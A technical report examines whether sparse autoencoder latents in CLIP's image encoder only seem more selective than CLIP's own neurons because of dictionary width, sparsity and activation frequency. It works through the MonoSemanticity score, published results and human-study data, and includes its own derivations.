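# Dictionary width, sparsity and activation frequency as confounds when CLIP neurons are compared with sparse autoencoder latents

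## What is being compared when a CLIP neuron is set against a sparse autoencoder latent?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One processes images and the other text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A photograph and a fitting caption get vectors that point in similar directions. Other systems have since reused the image network. LLaVA, for instance, feeds the network's output to a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures.

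To learn what a number inside CLIP represents, researchers can collect the images on which it is largest, but those images often have little in common. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite CLIP's internal vectors as lists, usually longer ones, in which nearly every entry is zero. The images on which a single entry is largest often do share a subject, such as koalas or hockey. This is the basis for the claim that SAE units are far more selective than CLIP's own. But the two kinds of unit also differ in ways that have little to do with concepts, and some of those differences can change a selectivity score on their own.

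### CLIP's image encoder

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For each batch of N = 32,768 pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the image and text vectors) of the N true pairings and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Training uses no object labels, so the network learns to represent whatever helps it match images to texts.

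Most of the numbers below are for the version labelled ViT-L/14-336px. ViT stands for vision transformer, L for large and 14 for the size of an image patch in pixels. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), "336px" marks a ViT-L/14 trained for one more round on higher-resolution images. The encoder cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 patches and turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers, called a token. It also adds a class token, which belongs to no patch. This token starts out the same for every picture and picks up information from the patches as it passes through 24 layers.

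In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. The MLP expands the token into a hidden layer and applies a nonlinear function to every hidden unit. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the token's current vector. The running sum is the residual stream, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes as the main communication channel in a transformer. After the last layer, CLIP keeps only the class token, normalises it, and multiplies it by a projection matrix (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, *From What to How*, 2025). In ViT-L/14 this gives the 768 numbers that CLIP compares with a text vector.

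### Which neurons?

The word "neuron" can therefore mean a coordinate of the residual stream, a coordinate of the output projection, or a hidden unit of an MLP. The most direct comparison of neurons with SAE units comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Their neurons are the 1,024 coordinates of the class token in the residual stream after layer 11, 17, 22 or 23, or else the 768 coordinates of the output projection. None of them is an MLP hidden unit. (They also write "neuron" for the hidden units of the SAE. The more common word for those, "latent", avoids the confusion.)

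This choice matters because there is little reason to expect a coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes special and may encourage the network to line up its features with them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no coordinate-wise nonlinearity. If we multiply every vector in it by a rotation matrix R, and every weight matrix that reads from the stream undoes the rotation first, the network computes the same function as before (apart from a small effect of the normalisation step), even though all 1,024 coordinates now hold different numbers. Elhage and colleagues give the residual stream as an example of a basis that isn't privileged, and they typically reserve the word "neuron"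 for privileged bases, so Pach's neurons would not count as neurons under that usage.

The coordinate axes of the output projection are also arbitrary. CLIP compares an image vector x and a text vector t only by the angle between them, and (Rx)·(Rt) = x·t for every rotation R, so rotating both projections together would not change any prediction.

If the axes are arbitrary, each feature spreads over all of them. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, estimate that each coordinate is expected to hold roughly 1/√d of a feature's magnitude, where d is the number of coordinates, or 1/32 for d = 1,024. A single coordinate then holds a small part of every feature present in the image, so asking whether it stands for one concept is much like asking the same of a random direction.

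In practice the axes are not quite arbitrary. In a language model with 200 million parameters, the same three authors found that a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. Kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails that should equal 3 if the basis is not privileged, was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the vectors at random. They ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors as causes, and suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm. Adam rescales the update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Later work supports this suspicion. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a variant of Adam that keeps its running averages in a rotated basis, which nearly eliminates the extreme coordinates. An undated LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that a small language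 model trained with plain gradient descent has no privileged basis.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP with Adam too, so its residual coordinates may be somewhat less arbitrary than the rotation argument implies. The difference is probably small, since *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) finds far lower kurtosis in vision transformers than in language models of similar size. Those vision transformers learned to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so applying the result to CLIP is an inference. Even a coordinate with extremely large values may not track a concept.

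CLIP seems to represent concepts. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) describes a feature in a CLIP vision transformer that responds to classes of image that look very different but seem broadly related to morbidity. It is still unclear which directions represent such concepts, and how many there are.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the older vision model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but it can fit exponentially many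 nearly perpendicular ones. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference is a minor problem if features are rarely present together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, two dimensions held only the two most important of five features when the features were always present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the two dimensions held all five, arranged as a pentagon.

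Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four features, where exactly one feature is present at a time and each requires a different prediction. A neuron that responds to one feature gives a loss of about 0.8, while one that responds to two gives a loss of about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. In the residual stream, polysemanticity could have a simpler explanation. If CLIP had exactly 1,024 features on 1,024 perpendicular directions, every coordinate would still look polysemantic unless those directions happened to align with the axes. A rotation would then be enough to separate the features, without a wider dictionary.

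### How a sparse autoencoder produces latents

SAEs build on decades of work in sparse coding and dictionary learning, as the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, points out. An SAE takes a vector v from one CLIP layer, computes a list of latents z, and rebuilds v from them:

z = σ(E(v − b))

v̂ = Dz + b

Here E is the encoder matrix, D the decoder matrix, b a learned offset, and σ an activation function that sets most entries of z to zero and leaves the rest positive. Each latent owns one column of D, its direction in the layer's space, so the rebuilt vector v̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimise

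L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λS(z)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, S is a penalty on lists with too much activity, and λ sets its weight. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts or to human judgement. The variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity.

- **ReLU.** The activation function replaces negative values with zero, and S(z) is the sum of the latents' values. This is the version that Bricken and colleagues used, on the MLP hidden layer of a small language model. The penalty also shrinks the latents that remain active.
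- **TopK.** The SAE keeps the k largest latents for each input and drops the rest, so it needs no penalty. An auxiliary loss gives latents that have stopped activating a share of the leftover error to reconstruct, in the hope of reviving them.
- **BatchTopK.** Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest latents across a batch of n inputs, so that a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. In one of their dictionaries the number ran from a single latent to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold takes the place of the batch.
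- **Matryoshka.** Pach and colleagues order the latents and require the first 6.25%, the first 18.75% and the first 43.75% to reconstruct the input on their own, as well as the full set. They combine this with BatchTopK.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) use the name Matryoshka for a different design in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. They train one dictionary at many values of k at once and can leave every positive latent active at inference, so results for the two designs are not interchangeable.

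### The quantities that differ

The **width** of a dictionary is its number of latents, and the **expansion factor** is the width divided by the dimension of the layer. An expansion factor of 16 on the output projection gives 16 × 768 = 12,288 latents.

**L0** is the average number of latents that are active (greater than zero) on one image. Pach and colleagues set k = 20 but measured L0 values between 19.2 and 25.1 because of the threshold at test time. Zaigrajew and colleagues instead define L0 as the share of latents that are zero. They report 0.829 for one Matryoshka dictionary, so 17% of its latents are active. At a width of 6,144, that would be about 1,050 per image, roughly fifty times as many as in Pach's dictionaries.

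**Activation frequency** is the share of images on which a unit is active. Its average over a dictionary is L0 divided by width, because counting activations by image or by latent gives the same total. With an L0 of 20 and a width of 12,288, the average latent is active on 0.16% of images, or about 80 of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. Individual latents can be active far more or less often than this.

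A **dead latent** is never active on the evaluation images. Whether a latent counts as dead can depend on which images are used. In one TopK dictionary, Zaigrajew and colleagues counted 335 dead latents on the training data and none on ImageNet. An **ultra-rare latent** is active on so few images that its selectivity score is based on very few pairs of images. Five images, for example, make only ten pairs. Researchers use different cutoffs. Pach and colleagues set aside latents with fewer than 16 activating training images, which excluded 10 of 12,288. Dreyer and colleagues required at least 20 activations, and only 17,455 of their 30,000 latents passed. The number of activating images also depends on the size of the image set. A latent active on 16 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would be active, on average, on 0.6 of the 50,000 validation images.

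The table sets CLIP's output projection beside the Matryoshka dictionary with expansion factor 16 that Pach and colleagues trained on it.

| | CLIP output projection | SAE dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 768 | 12,288 |
| Possible values | positive or negative | zero or positive |
| Units active per image (L0) | 768 | about 20 |
| Average activation frequency | 100% | 0.16% |
| Units with fewer than 16 activating training images | 0 | 10 |
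| Origin of each unit's direction | an arbitrary axis, or nearly so | training for sparse reconstruction |

The 768 in the left column counts any non-zero value as activity, including negative ones. Counting only values greater than zero, as is done for latents, would give a lower number, but still far above 20.

### Confounds

A confound is a difference between two groups that can itself affect the outcome, so that one cannot tell whether it or the cause under study is responsible. For example, Dreyer and colleagues counted the different concept labels assigned to each set of units in CLIP, and found 5,363 for an SAE but fewer than 500 for principal component analysis, a classical method that rotates the axes towards the directions of greatest variation. A layer with 1,024 dimensions has at most 1,024 principal components, whereas the comparison included 17,455 SAE latents, so the difference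 in the number of units guaranteed some of the gap in labels.

Not everyone has to treat sparsity as a nuisance. It is the purpose of an SAE, and a user who only wants units that are easy to label can fairly count it as part of the benefit. The stronger conclusion, that the SAE has found the concepts CLIP itself works with, needs the latents to beat other units that are just as numerous and just as rarely active. Pach and colleagues, who score each unit by the similarity of the images that activate it, compare latents with CLIP's own coordinates and with other dictionaries, but not with a random control. That leaves five questions:

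- **Width:** do latents still score higher when the dictionary has no more units than the layer?
- **L0:** how much of the gain comes simply from allowing few units to be active on each image?
- **Activation frequency:** would a CLIP neuron look selective too if it counted as active only on its strongest 0.16% of images?
- **Dead and ultra-rare latents:** how far do they shift the average and the best scores?
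- **Random baseline:** would random directions, or a dictionary trained on a network with untrained weights, do nearly as well?

Any two of width, L0 and average activation frequency determine the third. Doubling the width at a constant L0 halves the average frequency, so an experiment that appears to test only the effect of width also tests the effect of activation frequency.

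## How much more selective than CLIP neurons are latents reported to be?

Pach and colleagues report that the average latent scores roughly 2 to 17 times as high as the average CLIP neuron, depending on the layer and the dictionary. The best latent in each dictionary scores between 0.57 and 1.00, out of a maximum of 1, while every neuron scores about 0.01. The size of the gap depends heavily on the image model used to measure how similar images are. With a different model, the average latent still scores higher than the average neuron, but at most 1.3 times as high.

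### The experiment

Pach and colleagues trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries with expansion factors of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 at each of the five places in CLIP where they scored neurons (four layers of the residual stream and the output projection). All 60 dictionaries use K = 20, and the widest have 65,536 latents.

Training took 100,000 steps, each on 4,096 activation vectors from ImageNet's training images. With one vector per image and 1.28 million images, each image was used about 320 times. The dictionaries explain between 64% and 79% of the variance in the activations. The latents' scores therefore describe only part of what the layer encodes, whereas the neurons together hold the whole vector.

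The team scored neurons and latents with the same formula on the 50,000 validation images, which were not used to train the dictionaries. The main reference encoder was the base-sized version of DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained without captions or labels. Its measure of similarity therefore does not come from CLIP.

### How the MonoSemanticity score works

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) of a unit takes four steps.

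1. **Similarity.** The reference encoder turns every image into an embedding. The similarity s of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
2. **Normalisation.** The unit's activations a are rescaled to run from 0 to 1: ã = (a − min a) / (max a − min a). The image with the lowest activation gets 0 and the image with the highest gets 1.
3. **Pair weights.** Each pair of images gets the weight r = ãₙ × ãₘ, which is large only if the unit responds strongly to both.
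4. **Weighted average.** The score is the sum of r × s over all pairs, divided by the sum of r over all pairs.

With 50,000 images there are about 1.25 billion pairs.

In a hypothetical set of four images, two show koalas (A and B), one shows a hockey match (C) and one shows a pencil (D). The koala images have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. A latent's activations on images A to D are 4, 3, 0 and 0, which normalise to 1, 0.75, 0 and 0. A neuron's activations are 2, −1, 1 and −2, which normalise to 1, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.

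| Pair | Similarity | Weight for the latent | Weight for the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (two koalas) | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| A and C (koala, hockey) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B and C (koala, hockey) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Any pair with D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

For the latent, only the koala pair counts, so MS = (0.75 × 0.8) / 0.75 = 0.8. For the neuron, MS = (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.1875 × 0.1) / (0.25 + 0.75 + 0.1875) = 0.294 / 1.188, or about 0.25.

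Koala B still counts even though the neuron's activation on it is negative, because the normalisation measures from the neuron's minimum, not from zero. An image on which the latent is inactive gets a weight of exactly zero, so adding a thousand unrelated images of this kind would leave the latent's score at 0.8.

Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, found a faster way to compute the same number. Scale every embedding h to length 1. Then

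‖Σ ãₙhₙ‖² = Σ ãₙ² + 2 × (the sum of r × s over all pairs)

and likewise

(Σ ãₙ)² = Σ ãₙ² + 2 × (the sum of r over all pairs).

A program can therefore compute both sums over pairs from totals collected in one pass through the images. For 50,000 images, this cut the computing time from 18.8 minutes to 0.9 seconds. The identity also shows that the MS is the squared length of the unit's weighted average embedding, apart from a small correction for pairing an image with itself, so a unit scores high if the embeddings of its images all point in nearly the same direction.

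### Two printed versions of the formula

The formula printed in the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* divides the weighted sum of similarities by N(N − 1), the number of ordered pairs of images, instead of by the sum of the weights. In the example above, this would give the latent a score of 0.10 and the neuron 0.05.

The difference is very large for sparse units. If a latent is active on 80 of 50,000 images, at most 80 × 79 = 6,320 of the 2.5 billion ordered pairs have a non-zero weight. Under the preprint's equation, the latent's score could not exceed about 0.0000025, however similar the 80 images were. The preprint's tables list latents with scores of 0.57 and above, so this equation cannot have produced those scores.

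The released code, which divides by the sum of the weights, confirms this. The version that Pach and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025 also gives that form, as do Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues. All the scores below use it.

The two groups' calculations still differ in how they treat dead latents. A dead latent's weights add up to zero, so the ratio is undefined. Pach's code leaves these latents out of the average, while Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give them a score of 0. A dictionary with many dead latents can therefore get a lower average under the second convention.

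### The reported scores

The table shows the scores from the appendix of the preprint. Each range covers both types of SAE and all six expansion factors.

| Layer | Average neuron, DINOv2 | Average latent, DINOv2 | Best latent, DINOv2 | Average neuron, CLIP ViT-B | Average latent, CLIP ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0135 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.61–1.00 | 0.484 | 0.52–0.55 |
| 17 | 0.0135 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.65–1.00 | 0.484 | 0.54–0.58 |
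| 22 | 0.0135 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.66–1.00 | 0.482 | 0.59–0.63 |
| 23 | 0.0135 | 0.12–0.22 | 0.72–1.00 | 0.481 | 0.54–0.62 |
| Output projection | 0.0135 | 0.12–0.23 | 0.57–1.00 | 0.481 | 0.54–0.62 |

With DINOv2, the neurons' scores are almost identical. They average 0.0135 at all five places, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less, and the best and worst both round to 0.01. A likely reason is that a neuron gives nearly every pair of images some weight, which pulls its score towards the average similarity of two arbitrary images. It would be surprising if a thousand neurons in layer 11 and a thousand in layer 23 were all equally unselective.

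Scores vary far more among latents than among neurons. In the Matryoshka dictionary with expansion factor 4 on layer 22, the average score is 0.23 and the standard deviation is 0.19. The lowest-scoring latents in the widest dictionaries score between −0.10 and −0.14, below every neuron. The average latent scores 0.13 to 0.22 above the average neuron in layer 22, but only 0.02 to 0.05 above it in layer 11. Matryoshka dictionaries mostly score higher than BatchTopK ones, but BatchTopK scores higher in layer 23 at the largest width.

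The best latents are therefore not typical. Pach and colleagues illustrate a score of 0.9 with a latent whose 16 strongest images are all close-ups of koalas and another whose images all show hockey. As the score falls, the images become less alike, and at the low end they show completely different things. The average score is 0.23, far below that of the koala latent. The maximum is also unreliable for this comparison, because the widest dictionaries have 64 times as many latents as the layer has neurons, and so more chances of a high score. A score of 1.00 requires images with practically identical embeddings, which is easiest to reach for a latent that is active on only a few images.

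A dictionary could also reach a high average by holding many copies of the same koala latent. Pach and colleagues checked for this in the Matryoshka dictionary with expansion factor 16 on the output projection. They compared the 16 training images that activate each latent most strongly, and only about 16,000 of 75 million pairs of latents shared any image. This check could easily miss duplicates, because ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class and two latents that both respond to koalas could have entirely different top images.

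### How the reference encoder changes the gap

The first version of the preprint used a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, as its main reference encoder. Its main table reported 0.50 for the best neuron and 0.80 to 1.00 for the best latents. Later versions moved those figures to the appendix and instead featured results based on DINOv2, which were 0.01 for the best neuron and 0.57 to 1.00 for the best latents.

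The averages change even more. For the same latents and images, the average latent in the Matryoshka dictionary on layer 22 with expansion factor 4 scores 17 times as high as the average neuron with DINOv2 (0.23 against 0.0135), but only 1.3 times as high with CLIP ViT-B (0.63 against 0.48).

Most of this change comes from the different starting points of the two scales. In the embedding space of CLIP ViT-B, even two unrelated images seem to have a similarity of nearly 0.5, so no broadly active unit can score much lower than that. This makes the raw ratios misleading. The average latent covers 22% of the distance from the average neuron's score to a perfect score of 1 with DINOv2, and 29% with CLIP ViT-B. On this measure the CLIP-based gap is slightly larger, although the raw ratios suggest it is smaller.

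The baseline depends partly on preprocessing. If unrelated images have a high average similarity, their embeddings must share a direction, and subtracting the mean embedding from each one would remove it. The released code contains a line that does this, but it is commented out. With centred embeddings, neurons would probably score close to zero for both encoders.

DINOv2 still has one clear advantage over CLIP ViT-B as a measure of image similarity. OpenAI trained CLIP ViT-B with the same method and data as ViT-L, so the two models may make the same errors in measuring similarity. A latent that groups images because of such an error would score well with CLIP ViT-B and poorly with DINOv2.

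### Results for other vision models

Pach and colleagues also trained Matryoshka dictionaries on the last layers of three other image encoders. SigLIP, from Google, learns from pairs of images and texts, as CLIP does. AIMv2, from Apple, learns to predict both image patches and text. The version of WebSSL that they used learns to fill in hidden parts of images, without any text. The best latents score as follows, with DINOv2 as the reference encoder and an expansion factor of 4.

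| Encoder | Best neuron | Best latent |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| SigLIP | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| AIMv2 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| WebSSL | 0.01 | 0.92 |

So the gap is not unique to CLIP, or even to models that learn from text. But the best neuron in each of the four encoders scores 0.01 after rounding, which is suspicious given how differently the encoders were trained. The neurons' scores may mostly reflect the measure and the image set.

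The preprint also reports averages for SigLIP, with CLIP ViT-B as the reference encoder. Neurons average 0.48 in all four layers tested. Latents average 0.50 to 0.54 in layers 11, 16 and 21, and 0.58 to 0.62 in the last layer. In layer 21 the best neuron scores 0.54, which equals the highest dictionary average for that layer and exceeds most of the others. Layer 16 is similar, with a best neuron of 0.53 and average latents of 0.51 to 0.53. In layer 11 the average latent is slightly ahead, at 0.50 to 0.52 against 0.49 for the best neuron. The best latents have a clear advantage in these three layers, scoring between 0.61 and 1.00.

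One team measured all of these gaps with one score. A separate measure, such as the share of a unit's images that belong to a single class, would be a useful check.

### The human study

Pach and colleagues tested the score against human judgement with 1,000 questions on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each question, annotators saw two grids, each showing the 16 ImageNet training images that most strongly activate one unit, and were asked "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, and the majority decided. The 71 annotators gave a median of 24 answers each and earned $0.02 per answer.

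The team drew units at random from four sources: the neurons of CLIP's last layer, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka dictionary for that layer, and a BatchTopK dictionary for the last layer of SigLIP. All three dictionaries had an expansion factor of 4. The team chose pairs so that small, medium and large differences in MS were well represented. The table shows how often the majority picked the unit with the higher MS; guessing would give 50%.

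| Difference in MS (DINOv2) | Pairs | Agreement with MS, DINOv2 | Agreement with MS, CLIP ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

The overall agreement differs between versions of the paper. The text of the preprint gives 79.0% overall and 93.5% for the largest differences, although its appendix lists 1.00 for the latter. The NeurIPS version gives 82.8% overall, rising from 56.6% for the smallest differences to 100.0% for the largest. The 82.8% is an average that counts all nine intervals equally, and weighting them by the number of pairs gives about 81%. The 93.5% may have been taken by mistake from a second table in the appendix, which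 groups the pairs by their difference under CLIP ViT-B and lists 0.93 for the largest differences. The appendix doesn't explain the 79.0%. These discrepancies are small, and agreement clearly rises with the difference in every version.

The study therefore supports using the MS to rank two units when their scores are far apart. It is much less informative about pairs with close scores. In the lowest interval, people agreed with the score's ranking for 56% of 126 pairs, which is not clearly better than guessing, and the difference between an average latent and an average neuron in layer 11 falls within that interval. At the output projection, the averages differ by 0.11 to 0.22, and people agreed with the ranking about two times in three for differences of that size.

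The study also cannot show which reference encoder gives the right size of gap, because people were asked only which grid was more coherent, not by how much. The last two columns of the table are nearly the same, even though the average latent is up to 17 times as selective as the average neuron under one encoder and 1.3 times as selective under the other.

Pach and colleagues also don't report a separate result for comparisons between neurons and latents. Since all CLIP neurons score about 0.01 with DINOv2, two of them can't differ by 0.1, so every pair in the other eight intervals includes at least one latent. But they don't report how many of these pairs compare a latent with a neuron and how many compare two latents. High agreement on pairs of latents would show that the MS can distinguish a koala latent from a muddled one, but not that people find neurons as incoherent as a score of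 0.01 implies. Pach and colleagues planned to release the pairs, the answers and the activations, which should make it possible to work out the split.

The annotators' judgments and the MS are also based on different sets of images. The annotators saw 16 images out of 1.28 million, whereas the MS includes every validation image on which a unit has any weight. In a dictionary of 3,072 latents, the average latent is active on about 8,300 training images, while a neuron has a value on every training image. The images that activate a unit most strongly can look coherent when the rest do not. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a CLIP latent whose top images are all of polar bears and ice, while its weaker ones include sports and food. A neuron could likewise have 16 fairly similar top images and still score 0.01, because the MS also counts the many images that activate it moderately.

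## Why does a neuron that is active on every image score so low?

A CLIP neuron scores about 0.01 because it gives nearly every image some weight. Its MS is therefore an average over nearly all pairs of images, and most pairs have little in common. Even if the 500 images that activate such a neuron most strongly all showed the same thing, it would score about 0.0137, almost exactly the average similarity of all pairs. A latent active only on those 500 images would score 0.8.

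### How the score depends on activation density

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues proved an identity by which a unit's MS is nearly the squared length of its weighted average embedding. The derivation starts from that identity. The later steps and the worked examples are this report's own calculations, not published results, and they use three quantities.

- **h** is the mean embedding of all N images, after scaling each embedding to length 1.
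- c is the standard deviation of the normalised activation ã, divided by its mean.
- **r** is the covariance between the standardised activation (ã minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation) and the embeddings. It is a vector with one entry per coordinate of the embedding, and is unrelated to the pair weight r in the definition of the MS.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. If m is the mean of ã, its standard deviation is mc, so the average of ãₙhₙ is m**h** + mc**r**. Dividing by m gives the weighted average embedding:

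Σ ãₙhₙ / Σ ãₙ = **h** + c**r**

The MS leaves out the pairing of an image with itself. The correction for this depends only on ε = Σ ãₙ² / (Σ ãₙ)², which works out as (1 + c²) / N. The exact score is

MS = (‖**h** + c**r**‖² − ε) / (1 − ε)

For a typical neuron and 50,000 images, ε is about 0.00002, so we can ignore it:

MS ≈ ‖**h** + c**r**‖² = ‖**h**‖² + 2c(**h**·**r**) + c²‖**r**‖²

The first term, ‖**h**‖², equals the average similarity of all image pairs to within about 1/N. It depends on the image set and the reference encoder, not on the unit. What the unit encodes affects the score only through **r**, which is always multiplied by c, so when c is small, the score stays close to ‖**h**‖² for almost any **r**.

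The size of c depends on how unevenly a unit's activation is spread over the images. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve, the lowest and highest of 50,000 values typically lie about 4.25 standard deviations from the mean. After normalisation the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1/8.5, or 0.118, so c is about 0.235 and c² about 0.055. A latent that is equally active on a share p of the images and zero on the rest has c² = (1 − p)/p, which is 99 for p = 1%. The last column of the table gives N / (1 + c²), the number of equally weighted images that would produce the same ε.

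| Unit, scored on 50,000 images | c² | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron with bell-shaped activations | 0.055 | 47,400 |
| The same neuron with a mean of zero and negative values set to zero | 2.1 | 15,900 |
| Latent equally active on 10% of images | 9 | 5,000 |
| Latent equally active on 1% of images | 99 | 500 |
| Latent equally active on 0.16% of images | 624 | 80 |

So for the same **r**, the last term of the formula is 1,800 times as large for a latent active on 1% of images as for a neuron with bell-shaped activations. c² is even higher for latents whose activation varies across the images that activate them.

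Low density does not by itself raise the expected score. If a latent is active on 500 images chosen at random, its **r** is only sampling noise, and its expected MS is the average similarity of all pairs, the same as for the neuron. This result requires the correction ε. If a latent activates equally on five unrelated images, ε is 0.2, and the approximate formula gives a score of about 0.2, while the exact formula gives roughly zero on average.

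The formula also limits how high a neuron can score. Since all embeddings have length 1, their total variance is 1 − ‖**h**‖², and the length of **r** cannot exceed the square root of that. If we take 0.0135 as the value of ‖**h**‖² with DINOv2, the highest MS that any unit with c² = 0.055 could reach is (0.116 + 0.235 × 0.993)², or about 0.12. A neuron could reach that score only if all the differences between 50,000 images lay along a single line in embedding space and the neuron followed that line exactly. The limit for real images must be much lower. The average latent in CLIP's last two layers and output projection scores between 0.12 and 0.23, depending on the dictionary, so no bell-shaped neuron could match the average in most of those dictionaries, whatever it encoded.

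### A neuron with 500 coherent images

Suppose a neuron has bell-shaped activations over 50,000 images. Its 500 strongest images all show one concept, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.8. All other pairs have an average similarity of 0.0135, and among the remaining 49,500 images the neuron's activation is unrelated to their content. Five hundred is a generous number, since ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class.

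The strongest 1% of a bell curve lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. After normalisation, the 500 images have an average activation of 0.81, against 0.5 for the whole set. They hold 1% × 0.81 / 0.5 = 1.63% of the total weight. The pairs *within* this group hold the square of that share, which is 0.026%. The score is therefore

MS = 0.00026 × 0.8 + 0.99974 × 0.0135 ≈ 0.0137

If only one class of 50 images, such as koalas, were at the top, the score would be 0.0135. For a latent that is active on the 500 images and inactive on the rest, every pair with nonzero weight has a similarity of 0.8, so the MS is 0.8.

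Part of this difference is real, because the latent separates the concept from everything else more sharply than the neuron does. In the formula, the latent's **r** is therefore 3.7 times as long as the neuron's, but its c is 42 times as large. The sharper separation alone hardly changes the score, since combining the latent's **r** with the neuron's c gives only 0.0144.

The 500 coherent images raise the neuron's score by only about 0.0002, while the scores of real CLIP neurons have a standard deviation of up to 0.0004 within a layer, so such a neuron would not stand out from the others. We could not tell from a real CLIP neuron's MS whether it has such images, and this result does not show that any do.

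The human study could be more informative, because annotators judged only the 16 strongest images. In the example, the neuron's 16 and the latent's 16 would look equally coherent even though the scores differ by almost 0.8. According to the NeurIPS version of the paper, the detailed results of the study are now available. If they include the planned file of activations, anyone can compute c for the neurons in it and check whether the bell curve is a fair assumption.

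### Neuron scores follow the reference encoder

If neuron scores mostly reflect ‖**h**‖², they should change with the reference encoder but stay about the same across the layers and networks being scored. The averages in Pach and colleagues' preprint fit this prediction well.

| Neurons | Reference encoder | Average MS of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, five places | DINOv2 | 0.0135 at every place |
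| CLIP, five places | CLIP ViT-B | 0.4812 to 0.4840 |
| SigLIP, four layers | CLIP ViT-B | 0.4805 to 0.4811 |

Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP ViT-B raises the average by 0.47, while switching layers or moving from CLIP to SigLIP changes it by at most 0.0035. The best neurons of WebSSL and AIMv2 fit the same pattern, and both score 0.01 to two decimal places with DINOv2.

The agreement isn't perfect. With CLIP ViT-B as the reference encoder, neuron scores within a CLIP layer have a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008, about twenty times as large as with DINOv2. The formula predicts some increase, because the term 2c(**h**·**r**) grows with the length of **h**, and **h** is about six times as long for CLIP ViT-B as for DINOv2 (0.69 against 0.12). The rest might come from a stronger **r**, because two CLIP models with the same training data may well vary along similar directions. A few neurons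 also have scores clearly different from the average, including the SigLIP neurons at 0.53 and 0.54, so either their c or their **r** must be unusual.

There is less evidence on the other half of the prediction, that the scores should change with the image set. Pach and colleagues trained one Matryoshka dictionary on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of organisms, and reported its scores separately for five groups of latents. The lowest scores in the first four groups were 0.03 to 0.04, compared with 0.01 in the ImageNet dictionary with the same expansion factor. Photographs of organisms are probably more alike on average than ImageNet's mixture of animals, tools and vehicles, which would raise ‖**h**‖². But this is weak evidence at best, because these units are latents, not neurons, and the fifth group had a minimum of −0.05.

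A direct test takes little computation. Averaging the 50,000 scaled embeddings and squaring the length of the mean gives ‖**h**‖², which should be near 0.0135 for DINOv2 and 0.48 for CLIP ViT-B. The released scoring script prints the average score and the ten best and ten worst units, but not ‖**h**‖².

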